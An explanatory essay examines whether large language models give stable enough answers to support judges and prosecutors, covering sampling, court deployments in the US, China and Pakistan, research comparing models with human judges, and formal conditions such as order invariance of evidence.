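# Whether large language models are stable enough to support legal judgment

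## Where judges and prosecutors use language models

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, judges and prosecutors in several countries have begun to use these models to summarise case files, look up law and draft documents, and a few ask them for a view on the outcome. Most reported uses are decision support, meaning that the output informs a decision that a human makes and signs.

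Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist, and this failure has drawn the most attention. Their instability is harder to see. Two people who give a model the same evidence on the same charge may get different answers for reasons that carry no legal weight, such as one of them uploading the defence statement first, phrasing the question differently or asking again.

### From a case file to an answer

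The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. A ten-page draft ruling takes several thousand rounds. If the text ends with "On the charge of burglary the defendant is", the model computes the probabilities of "guilty" and "not" from all the preceding text and the patterns in its training data, without looking up a verdict.

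Picking a token usually involves chance, and engineers call the step sampling. A token with a probability of 0.7 comes up about seven times in ten. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "guilty" with a score of 2 and "not" with a score of 1 (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 1, the probability of "guilty" is 73%. It rises to 88% at 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the higher-scoring token practically every time. A low temperature therefore makes answers more repeatable, but it does not affect whether the higher-scoring token is the right answer or whether it would still score higher if the witness statements had been entered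 in a different order.

The context is all the text that enters the model's calculation. In a court product, it begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction written by the vendor or the court (for instance, to stay neutral and cite the record). Then come the documents, in some order, often with passages that a search engine has fetched from a legal database, and then the user's question. If the conversation continues, the earlier questions and the model's answers stay in the context. If a judge asks for a provisional view halfway through, that view therefore becomes part of the text from which the model produces its final answer. Only a run, a fresh submission with no memory of earlier ones, leaves out these previous exchanges.

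Anyone who consults a model about a case chooses the order of the evidence, the wording of the question and the model version, mostly without noticing. Ten exhibits can be entered in 3,628,800 different orders. A prosecutor may upload statements in the order the police took them, by surname, or in the order they were scanned. The question may be whether the evidence proves guilt or whether a reasonable doubt remains. Vendors replace their models every few months, and the new model may answer the same text differently.

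In some products the user makes few of these choices. Shlomo Klapper founded Learned Hand, a company that sells an AI tool to American courts. He has described the tool as a click-and-choose system in which judges don't have to write prompts, according to *Суд у США тестує ШІ для підготовки судових рішень у цивільних справах*, an article on the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. This spares judges from writing bad prompts, but presumably it also means that the company chooses the wording once for every judge who uses the product.

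### The decisions at stake

A criminal case offers at least five points at which someone could consult a model.

| Stage | Who answers for the decision | What someone could ask a model |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Prosecutor | Does the police report support a charge, and which one? |
| Bail | Judge or magistrate | Is the defendant likely to flee or reoffend before trial? |
| Guilt | Judge, or a jury where one sits | Does the evidence meet the standard of proof? |
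| Sentence | Judge | Where in the permitted range does this case fall? |
| Appeal | Appellate judges | Does the application raise an error worth hearing? |

At each stage, judges and prosecutors can ask a model for one of four kinds of help. It can summarise the file as a chronology or a list of disputed facts, find the statutes and precedents that govern the case, or put a decision into prose. It can also recommend the outcome itself, such as whether to bring a charge or grant a request.

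The borders between these uses leak. A summary that drops an alibi witness has tilted the case before anyone asks for a recommendation. A draft ruling has to come out for one side, so a model that drafts before the judge has decided is recommending an outcome, whatever the vendor calls it. (How far such a draft sways the judge who receives it is a separate matter.)

### What judges say they do

The best figures come from the United States federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, and received 112 responses. Linna said in Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) that the team knew of no earlier study of federal judges' AI use that used a random sample.

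Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common tool was Westlaw's AI research service, at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%. Judges used AI to review, search or analyse documents (31.8%), for legal research (30.0%), and to draft or edit (16.4%). Most of the drafting was of letters, emails and similar documents, and 1.8% of judges had drafted documents for filing in a case.

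Jaitley and colleagues report a figure of 10.9% for "decision making", a category that includes preparing questions for a hearing. Of the 110 judges who answered this part, five said they used AI to inform decisions and two said they used it to make them.

Fewer than one judge in four replied to the survey, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so. Of the 112 who replied, 31 were bankruptcy judges, who try no criminal cases, and only six sat on courts of appeals. The questions about tools and purposes did not separate criminal from civil work. The answers were also inconsistent, since 38.4% of judges said they had never used any listed tool, but 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen judges reported using a tool and also said they did not use AI in their work, perhaps because they did not count occasional use. Judges may not know what their clerks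 do, as several acknowledged, and the group reported more AI research by others in chambers (39.8%) than by themselves. The 60% figure therefore mostly describes judges trying out research tools, and the evidence of direct use on outcomes comes from only a handful of answers.

Wu interviewed Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, for the Washington Post report *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. Before a hearing, Rodriguez uses an AI tool to turn the court filings into a timeline, which would take his clerks up to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to an attorney or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.

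Rodriguez described uploading the whole record of a hypothetical age discrimination case and asking the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. The request is sensible, but a judge who asked for statements that suggest a lawful motive would get a different list from the same record. Rodriguez and the two state judges Wu interviewed, in California and Florida, all said they decide first and use AI for drafting afterwards.

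### Courts that have adopted a system

Courts are starting to contract for language model tools, which individual judges had previously experimented with. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The tool can match a judge's style using samples of their writing. The criminal courts were not using it when the pilot began.

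The court's judges may later use the tool in criminal cases. The news organisation CalMatters obtained documents showing that the contract, worth roughly $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the plan covers motions to suppress evidence, which determine what the prosecution may present at trial, and motions for relief after conviction. Two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues at a luncheon that the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court denied having any such plan but confirmed that the contract permits this use.

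Accounts of the pilot seem to differ on whether it involves live cases. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, which suggests that it does. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months if not years from implementing a tool of this type. The contract also allows testing on live cases. The pilot runs into early 2027.

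Michigan's Supreme Court began using Learned Hand in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in criminal as well as civil cases, a court spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. In its press release on the contract, Learned Hand (2025) reported that pilot users had tested the tool against the court's own work in past cases, and Klapper promised "consistent, transparent, and reliable legal reasoning".

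A comparison with past work cannot establish the promised consistency. It can show that the output resembles what court staff wrote about a file as it arrived. Finding out whether the output would have been the same with the exhibits in another order requires a different test. Learned Hand says that it tests for bias and accuracy, but CalMatters reported that the company had not yet published results. Its product combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a finding about any one of them would apply only partly to the product.

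The largest deployment is in China. The Shenzhen courts switched on their system on 28 June 2024, and by June 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Eleven judges worked on the project full time alongside a technology company. The developers further trained an existing Chinese language model on statutes, published judgments and legal scholarship. The system first handled civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal and administrative ones. The article gives no breakdown of the 600,000 cases, so the criminal share is unclear.

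The Shenzhen system's main functions are to summarise the facts from the parties' papers and identify the points in dispute, suggest questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, and draft the reasoning section of the judgment. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed about twenty judges and developers in 2024. He told Yicai that the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the model drafts any reasons, and then revises the draft. He does not expect that sequence to change for at least ten years.

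Deciding first protects the verdict from the draft, but less so from the other two functions, because the judge sees the summary and the suggested questions before making the preliminary decision. The engineers have also upgraded the underlying model several times, and this year the courts added an agent that plans its own steps through the case file to answer a judge's question, so a stability test from 2024 would not describe the current system. The stakes are also rising, because the Supreme People's Court has added the system to its national case-handling platform, with a trial in 23 courts before a general rollout.

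The UK government announced plans in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* to develop and test AI legal assistants in the Crown Court, which hears the most serious criminal cases in England and Wales. Judges would use the assistants to prepare, and the test would cover analysis of case material and legal research, according to Scottish Legal News in *England: Judges to test AI assistants*.

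### What prosecutors do

Nobody has published a comparable survey of prosecutors. The Texas District and County Attorneys Association was still asking its members to fill one in when it posted its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) survey* (2025) that November. There are only scattered local reports. Prosecutors in Utah's largest county use AI to review evidence, and the district attorney says that humans remain in control, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*. Prosecutors and public defenders in Ventura County, California, also use AI, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026), which reported in November on a forum where the district attorney and the public defender appeared together.

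A model's recommendation could matter most at charging, since many weak cases are dropped at that stage or not at all. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that some offices already report using AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence, and that companies market tools that prepare a first draft of the charges. They gave a widely used ChatGPT model real police reports of common low-level offences and generated more than 140,000 legal memos. The model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the prompt took the defence's perspective, the evidence was minimal, or the police had clearly violated the Constitution. This defect is different from instability, since a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

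Some AI in prosecutors' offices does not rely on language models. WVTF's *Norfolk prosecutors partner with Harvard to test new AI tool* (2026) reports that Norfolk, Virginia, has joined a 24-month Harvard study of a "triage score" meant to show whether a plea offer changes a defendant's risk of reoffending. A statistical score like this is normally calculated from fixed fields in a record, so rewording a question or reordering witness statements does not change it, though it may still be inaccurate or unfair.

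The known failures with language models have come from drafting. In late 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four felony cases within two months, after using generative AI to write or proofread them. One filing concerned a petition to release a man from jail. A former prosecutor who handled three of the cases said under oath that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI when the office had no policy or training on it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reported that an appeals court appointed a judge in August 2026 to consider sanctions against the district attorney. Elsewhere, one prosecutor resigned over a brief with fabricated quotations, and Georgia's Supreme Court disciplined another, according to the National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools*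 (2026).

Opposing counsel can easily expose an invented case by searching for it, but no such search will reveal an unstable recommendation. A prosecutor might read a memo that favours charging, find its citations sound and its reasoning fair, and sign. The same documents in reverse order might have produced an equally sound memo against charging, but nobody tested that. It is unclear how much a judge or prosecutor should rely on a draft or recommendation that would have differed had someone arranged the file differently.

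## The arguments for and against using a model as an aid

A recommendation that changes when the case file is rearranged is a poor guide. But courts have to compare it with current human judging, which is slow and not very consistent either. Advocates of decision support argue mainly from that comparison. Critics worry more about how the output affects the judge who reads it.

### Backlog and speed

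Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. At the end of 2024, Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in trial courts, and its judges had no support staff.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field experiment with a language model in a national court system. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial courts, and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received the tool and training in how to use it, another received AI access and general training on law and technology, and the third received only the general training. Judges who received the tool and training in its use were more likely to adopt it.

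*Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (Telkom University, 2026) reports that the median district was resolving 6.3% more cases after 487 judges had been through the programme. Districts with more trained judges gained more, and appeal rates fell slightly. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after training, and rated the later one better 59% of the time.

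The increase in resolved cases is the most convincing of these results. The quality check is weaker, because 59% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, and a language model may rate prose higher just because another language model helped write it. Fewer appeals could mean that the rulings were better, or that they looked harder to overturn.

Delay also causes harm, especially to a defendant waiting in jail. Klapper of Learned Hand told the Los Angeles Times that, as a law clerk, he had left some cases waiting for almost a year because he could not find the five hours he needed to get through their motions.

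Critics can accept all of this and still object to recommendations, since much of the time goes on reading, searching and typing, which a model can help with without recommending a decision. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, takes roughly this position. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI could save time on repetitive work such as civil motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial), which often cite the same cases and paragraphs. But he called using it to generate rulings "problematic".

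### Judges differ from one another

If one judge would give a burglar two years and another would give him five, his sentence depends on which judge hears the case. A model that treated the same facts the same way every time would remove that variation.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study in *Justice Quarterly*, offers direct evidence for this argument. It compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

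The accuracy claim is weaker than it sounds. Let μ be the judges' average sentence and X a sentence from whichever source is under test. The average squared distance between them is

E[(X − μ)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − μ)²

The last term is zero for the judges because μ is their average, so their whole distance comes from disagreement. For a model with little scatter, the distance comes mainly from the gap between its typical sentence and μ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judges' sentences have a standard deviation of three years and a model always gives two years more than their average. The judges score 9 and the model scores 4, so the model counts as closer to μ even though it adds two years to every defendant's sentence.

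The finding about scatter is better supported, but it compares 123 people with only a few programs. If a whole court system used one tool, sentences would probably be more consistent, provided every judge entered the same file in the same way and followed the answer. In practice, judges will upload documents in different orders and word their questions differently.

Human judges also respond to things that should not matter. In a study of 167 federal magistrate judges, researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt found that anchoring and framing influenced their decisions, according to Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments*. Anchoring is the pull of a number or opinion that someone has just seen. In an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006), experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards a number they had rolled on two dice.

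Models can fail in the same way. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts the dice experiment for an AI decision model called Jev. It adds one line about the sum of two dice before a fixed shoplifting case and finds that Jev's average sentence changes with the sum. Human inconsistency is therefore a good reason to look for an aid, but it doesn't show that the aid should be a model.

### Strict rule-following

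Some supporters argue that models apply the law more faithfully than judges do. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in which Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested language models on cases that other researchers had already given to federal judges.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the original experiment with the earlier case, in which 31 federal judges decided a simulated appeal about international war crimes. The four versions of the case varied whether a precedent favoured the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The law gave the defendant's personal characteristics no weight. Law professors who were surveyed expected the precedent to matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by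 45 percent between the two defendants.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. They then tried and failed to make the model decide more like the judges. They explained to it the theory of legal realism, which holds that factors outside the law influence rulings, and told it to treat sympathetic defendants differently, according to Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the paper.

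GPT-4o did resemble law students. When 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same case, they also followed the law rather than their sympathies, according to the abstract that Open Legal Blog Archive (2023) reprinted. The sample of judges was small, with about eight for each version of the case, but the judges differed enough from the students for the researchers to firmly reject the idea that the two groups behave alike.

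The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a car accident case that Posner and Saran took from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2024), a study of 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. Some sat in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, where judges follow a looser standard and weigh each state's connection to the dispute. The researchers also varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and which side attracted sympathy.

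Each judge had 50 minutes. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. Sympathy had no visible effect this time, so the war crimes result should not be taken to describe judges in general.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every condition of the follow-up, but some other models did not. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the models were completely consistent, while the judges gave inconsistent answers and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes.

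This is a strong result on a narrow task. A careful reader can look up which jurisdiction's law applies to a car accident, and a federal judge would often have a clerk do it. The original experiment was also public before these models came out, so their training data may have included it. A criminal trial mostly depends on questions that can't be looked up in a statute, such as whether to believe a witness.

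Commentators also disagree about whether strictness in applying the law is a merit. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but concedes that a judge applying a loose standard may depart from the obvious reading because the standard allows it. The University of Chicago Law School reported that Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. A Washington Post columnist, quoted in the school's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, thought the war crimes result showed either judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom".

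The answer probably depends on the stage of the case. Whether a defendant is likeable has nothing to do with whether he committed the burglary, and a judge who lets it affect the verdict has made a mistake. But at sentencing, the law often requires the judge to consider remorse or a hard childhood. A prosecutor also has wide discretion to drop a charge against a first-time shoplifter, and a model that charges whenever the elements of the offence are present would leave no room for that mercy.

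Not all models apply rules strictly. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models, like people, considered both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether someone had broken it. Anyone who chooses a model for its strictness should check that the particular model is strict.

### Reasons and responsibility

A court must explain its decision to the losing party, and a judge must take responsibility for that explanation. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a model helps to produce while a human judge keeps final control and responsibility. Even then, the written explanation can differ from the judge's actual reasons. If a judge refuses bail because of a threatening phone call and the model writes three paragraphs about the defendant's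 missed court dates, the appeal court will review reasons that the judge did not act on.

Models cannot reliably give reasons for their own recommendations either. In his lecture, as reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner pointed out that they write plausible legal arguments, but it isn't clear that these arguments have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

Judges' written reasons can also omit what influenced their decisions. In the war crimes experiment, Spamann and Klöhn found that the defendant's character affected the outcome, but the judges never mentioned it in their written reasons. They discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect. Many human rulings would fail a test that required judges to give their real reasons.

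This reply is more effective against the claim that judges' reasons are transparent than against the claim that someone has to be responsible. Counsel can question a judge during the hearing, and voters, colleagues or a disciplinary body can hold her to account afterwards. Posner said that in a case close enough to go either way, he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

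Litigants can challenge a model's role in a ruling only if they know it had one. Los Angeles judges do not have to disclose that they used the AI tool Learned Hand for research or to generate a ruling, court officials told the Los Angeles Times, although state rules require them to consider disclosure. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts' policies require disclosure only for documents written entirely with generative AI, CalMatters reported. A defendant might therefore never learn that a model drafted a ruling if the judge edited a few sentences of it.

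### Errors in rulings and filings

Last year two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, issued documents that cited nonexistent cases, misstated a plaintiff's allegations and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. According to Wu, the judges blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers found the errors, the judges corrected them, and the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised both judges. Neals then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

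These episodes and the false statements in four felony cases in Nevada County show that errors have reached both prosecutors' filings and judges' rulings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who collects such incidents, has documented hundreds worldwide, including nearly 90 in California courts since August 2024, CalMatters reported. Most involved lawyers or people representing themselves. The incidents don't show how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many documents AI helped to write without incident or how many errors went unnoticed.

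Vendors answer that legal products are safer than general chatbots because they draw on databases of real cases. According to Wu, a 2024 Stanford study found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were more reliable than general chatbots but still made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then, and the field changes a lot in two years. Learned Hand's Deep Verify process checks each sentence of a draft against its sources and gives the judge links to follow.

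Links to sources are most useful for catching invented cases. They help less with a misdescribed allegation, because the reader has to open the complaint and compare. Omitted facts are even harder to catch, because the summary has no sentence to check. These errors are a strong reason to verify everything a model writes. They would not justify banning models if verification were reliable and quick, but careful verification takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

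### The same tool in every court

A harsh model affects more defendants than a harsh judge does, because many courts can use the same model. Learned Hand says that trial courts in ten states use its product, and the Shenzhen system has assisted in more than 600,000 cases. One of the Los Angeles judges who spoke anonymously to CalMatters feared "a one-size-fits-all style of justice".

The effect on appeals could be as serious. An appeal is useful partly because different people review the case. If the trial and appeal judges consulted the same model, they could all repeat its mistake, and the appeal would be a much weaker check than it appeared. The defendant would see two courts agree and have no way of knowing that both had relied on one model.

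John Rizner, a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment. On this view, a court administrator who signs a software contract helps decide how judges will read the law, perhaps without realizing it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the hope that consulting models will make legal interpretation more objective.

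Klapper responds that scale makes bias easier to find. He conceded to CalMatters that his machine might be biased, but said, "I'm saying we can test it," and called this its advantage over humans. A researcher can indeed submit one case to a model a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a judge, and the vendor can then correct the fault everywhere at once. But that advantage exists only if someone runs the tests and lets outsiders see them, and only until the vendor changes the model.

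### Does it help that a human decides?

Supporters answer nearly every objection by saying that a human makes the decision. If the judge is free to reject a bad draft, the model's faults matter only when the judge shares or misses them.

Hochman disputes this reply in his objection to the Los Angeles pilot. The tool can draft a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that a California judge may give the parties before a hearing. He told the Los Angeles Times that when someone else proposes a position before the judge has taken one, "that greatly influences what the judge's position should be". A judge outside the pilot agreed that a tentative decision would become a "reference point" even if the judge did not adopt it.

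Hochman worries most about two criminal motions that the contract covers, the motion to suppress evidence and the motion for relief after conviction. If a defendant moves to suppress a gun that police found in his car, and the judge opens the file to a finished draft upholding the search, she may read the officer's testimony looking for support. If the draft had held the search unlawful, she might have noticed that the officer changed his account of why he stopped the car.

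The court's spokesman answered that clerks and research attorneys have long summarised, analysed and drafted for judges. Hochman had himself said that a clerk's tentative view has the same influence. His objection therefore applies to clerks as well as models, and the question is whether a model makes the problem worse. A judge can ask a clerk what made him hesitate, and she learns over the years how each clerk tends to lean. She has less chance to learn how a model leans if the vendor replaces it every few months.

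Experiments on how judges use a model's advice would settle more than analogies with clerks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* why comparing models with judges can't show whether a model helps them. A tool may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, because they may ignore its advice or follow it in the wrong cases. Courts are buying models for judges to use, but Posner and Saran's experiments and the study of retired judges all compared the model with humans instead of testing how humans use it.

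#### Evidence from older risk scores

Most of the research is about statistical risk scores, which some American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The Public Safety Assessment, for instance, uses nine factors to estimate a defendant's risk before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this literature and concluded that such scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. In one result they collect, advice changed 7% of predictions, and in another, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time.

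The 70% figure looks like heavy reliance, but a judge may agree with a score that had no influence on her. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates the two with a simple model. The judge has a default decision. With probability J she follows the recommendation whatever her default was, and otherwise she keeps the default. If a is the chance that her default matches the recommendation anyway,

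agreement = J + (1 − J) × a

Suppose a is 60% and J is 25% (invented numbers again). Agreement is then 70%, but the recommendation has changed only 10% of decisions, because she defers in a quarter of cases and would otherwise have disagreed in 40% of those.

The same paper considers the possibility that a judge becomes more responsive to recommendations as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If so, a small pilot could underestimate how much judges will rely on a tool after a full rollout.

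These findings count against the strongest version of Hochman's worry, since judges have had algorithmic advice for years and have not simply obeyed it. However, a risk score is a single number about one question, and the judge still has to write the ruling. A language model can draft the ruling in a style modelled on the judge's own, so rejecting the draft means more work. That could make judges more likely to follow a model's advice than a risk score, though the research on risk scores can't confirm this.

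#### Evidence from language models and from medicine

In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), a language model read personal profiles, predicted each person's risk of committing another crime within two years on a scale from 1 to 10, and explained its prediction. Participants' own scores shifted by more than one point on average with the explanation. In another part of the study, where the model explained recommendations, the average change was close to zero. The researchers think participants relied on the explanations to make the crime predictions. An experienced judge would presumably need them less, at least in a familiar kind of case.

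Hochman would have judges take a position before they see the draft, as the judges in Los Angeles, Florida and Texas whom Wu interviewed say they do. The best evidence on whether this protects them comes from pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI system's estimate, and then gave a final answer. Researchers usually measure such movement as the weight of advice, which is 0 if a person keeps the original estimate and 1 if the person adopts the advice completely. The average was 0.51, so the pathologists moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, and they moved further under time pressure.

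Advice can therefore still influence experts who have already formed a view. The experiment doesn't show whether the pathologists would have moved their estimates further towards the advice if they had seen it at the start. Moving towards the advice is also sensible when the advice is good. And a pathologist can choose a tumour estimate halfway between two numbers, while a judge must either admit the gun or exclude it.

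A trial with judges could test Hochman's claim about timing. Researchers would give every judge the same motion and a model's draft ruling, randomizing whether the draft grants or denies the motion and whether the judge sees it before or after recording a view. If rulings matched the draft more often among judges who saw it first, Hochman would be right. No published trial appears to have done this with judges and a language model. Interim judgments can influence later ones, so recording an early view may itself affect the ruling. The trial would therefore also need judges who saw no draft and recorded no early view.

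Until then, the reply that a human decides anyway is only partly convincing. Judges often override algorithms, but Wingate and Neals were also the humans in charge, and they missed the false citations. The reply is weakest in the courts with the most to gain from speed, because a judge with hundreds of waiting cases has the least time to form her own view. The pathologists, too, relied more on the machine when they were short of time.

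### Which arguments depend on stability

If a model gave the same answer to the same case however the question was phrased and whatever the order of the exhibits, some of these arguments would change a great deal and others hardly at all.

| Argument | With a perfectly stable model |
|---|---|
| Models clear backlogs | Little change for summaries and research; judges would spend less time repeating questions to check a recommendation |
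| Models are more consistent than judges | The argument needs this stability and fails without it |
| Models follow rules more strictly | The same rule would now give the same result in every arrangement of the file; whether strictness is good remains open |
| A judge must give and own reasons | No change |
| Models invent citations and misstate facts | No change, since a stable model can repeat the same false citation every time |
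| One tool spreads one bias | Worse, because no variation between courts would soften or reveal the bias |
| The draft sways the judge | The pull remains, but the draft would no longer depend on accidents of filing |

A failed stability test would most threaten the arguments from consistency and rule-following. The defendant's character did not affect GPT-4o's judgment in the war crimes appeal, as a supporter would hope. But in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), the same model's guilt ratings in simplified criminal cases changed with the order of the evidence and with whether it was asked for an interim judgment. The newer GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. A model can be unaffected by one legally irrelevant influence but affected by another, so a court has to test for each separately.

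## What a stable legal judgment requires

To test a model for each irrelevant influence, a tester has to specify what should stay the same when that influence changes. Suppose the file in a burglary case contains a neighbour's statement identifying the defendant and a record placing his phone across town. A clerk enters the file into a model and asks whether the defendant is guilty.

Let E be the evidence, o the order in which the clerk enters it, and s the procedure, which is everything else about how she asks the question, such as whether she asks for a provisional view halfway through. Because sampling involves chance, the same submission can end in different verdicts, so let g(E, o, s) be the share of runs that would end in "guilty" if she repeated it indefinitely.

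| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Run consistency | The identical text gets the same conclusion every time | g(E, o, s) is 0 or 1 |
| Order invariance | The conclusion does not depend on the sequence of the evidence | g(E, o, s) = g(E, o′, s) |
| Procedural invariance | The conclusion does not depend on steps that add no information | g(E, o, s) = g(E, o, s′) |
| Excluded facts | Adding a fact x that the law excludes does not move the conclusion | g(E + x, o, s) = g(E, o, s) |

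If the model gives a rating instead of a verdict, run consistency requires the same rating on every run, and the average rating replaces g in the other rows. No real model will satisfy the equations exactly, so a court also needs a statistical passing threshold.

A model can have run consistency without order invariance. At a temperature near zero, for example, it might answer "guilty" every time the neighbour's statement comes last and "not guilty" every time it comes first. A model that chose either verdict at random with equal probability, whatever the file contained, would have order invariance but not run consistency, since g would be 0.5 in every order.

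Deciding which facts belong in the last row takes legal knowledge. In *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) count a defendant's conduct, motives and repentance as legal elements, and treat gender and adult age as facts that should not affect the judgment. The list depends on the question being decided, since a previous conviction may be inadmissible when deciding guilt but central when deciding the sentence.

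It can also be hard to tell whether a step adds information. Zhang and colleagues recited rules of criminal law to the models before asking about a case, reasoning that a trained lawyer already knows the rules and would not be swayed. That reasoning seems fair for the presumption of innocence, but reading out the rule on repeat offenders just before a question may seem to imply that the defendant is one.

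### Why the order of the evidence should not matter

The usual argument for order invariance comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let G stand for guilt, I for innocence and A for a piece of evidence. The probability of guilt given A is

P(G | A) = P(A | G) × P(G) / P(A)

The same formula holds for innocence. Dividing one by the other cancels P(A) and leaves the odds form:

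P(G | A) / P(I | A) = [P(A | G) / P(A | I)] × [P(G) / P(I)]

The last factor is the prior odds, which are the odds of guilt without A. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) warns that the word "prior" wrongly suggests an order in time. Even if A is the first document in the file, the prior odds are the odds of guilt without it.

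Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of guilt are 1:4, or 20%. The neighbour's identification is 12 times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, and the phone record is one-third as probable. A reader who starts with the identification multiplies the odds by 12 to get 3:1, or 75%, then multiplies by 1/3 for the phone record to get 1:1, or 50%. A reader who starts with the phone record gets 1:12, or about 8%, and then reaches the same 50% after adding the identification.

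Halfway through, the two readers disagree sharply, as they should, because they have seen different evidence. Order invariance applies only to the final judgment.

#### When two pieces of evidence are related

This calculation assumes that the neighbour's statement and the phone record are independent, given guilt or innocence. Courts have convicted people by wrongly assuming independence. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, and genes or surroundings may predispose a family to such deaths. An appeal court eventually reversed her conviction.

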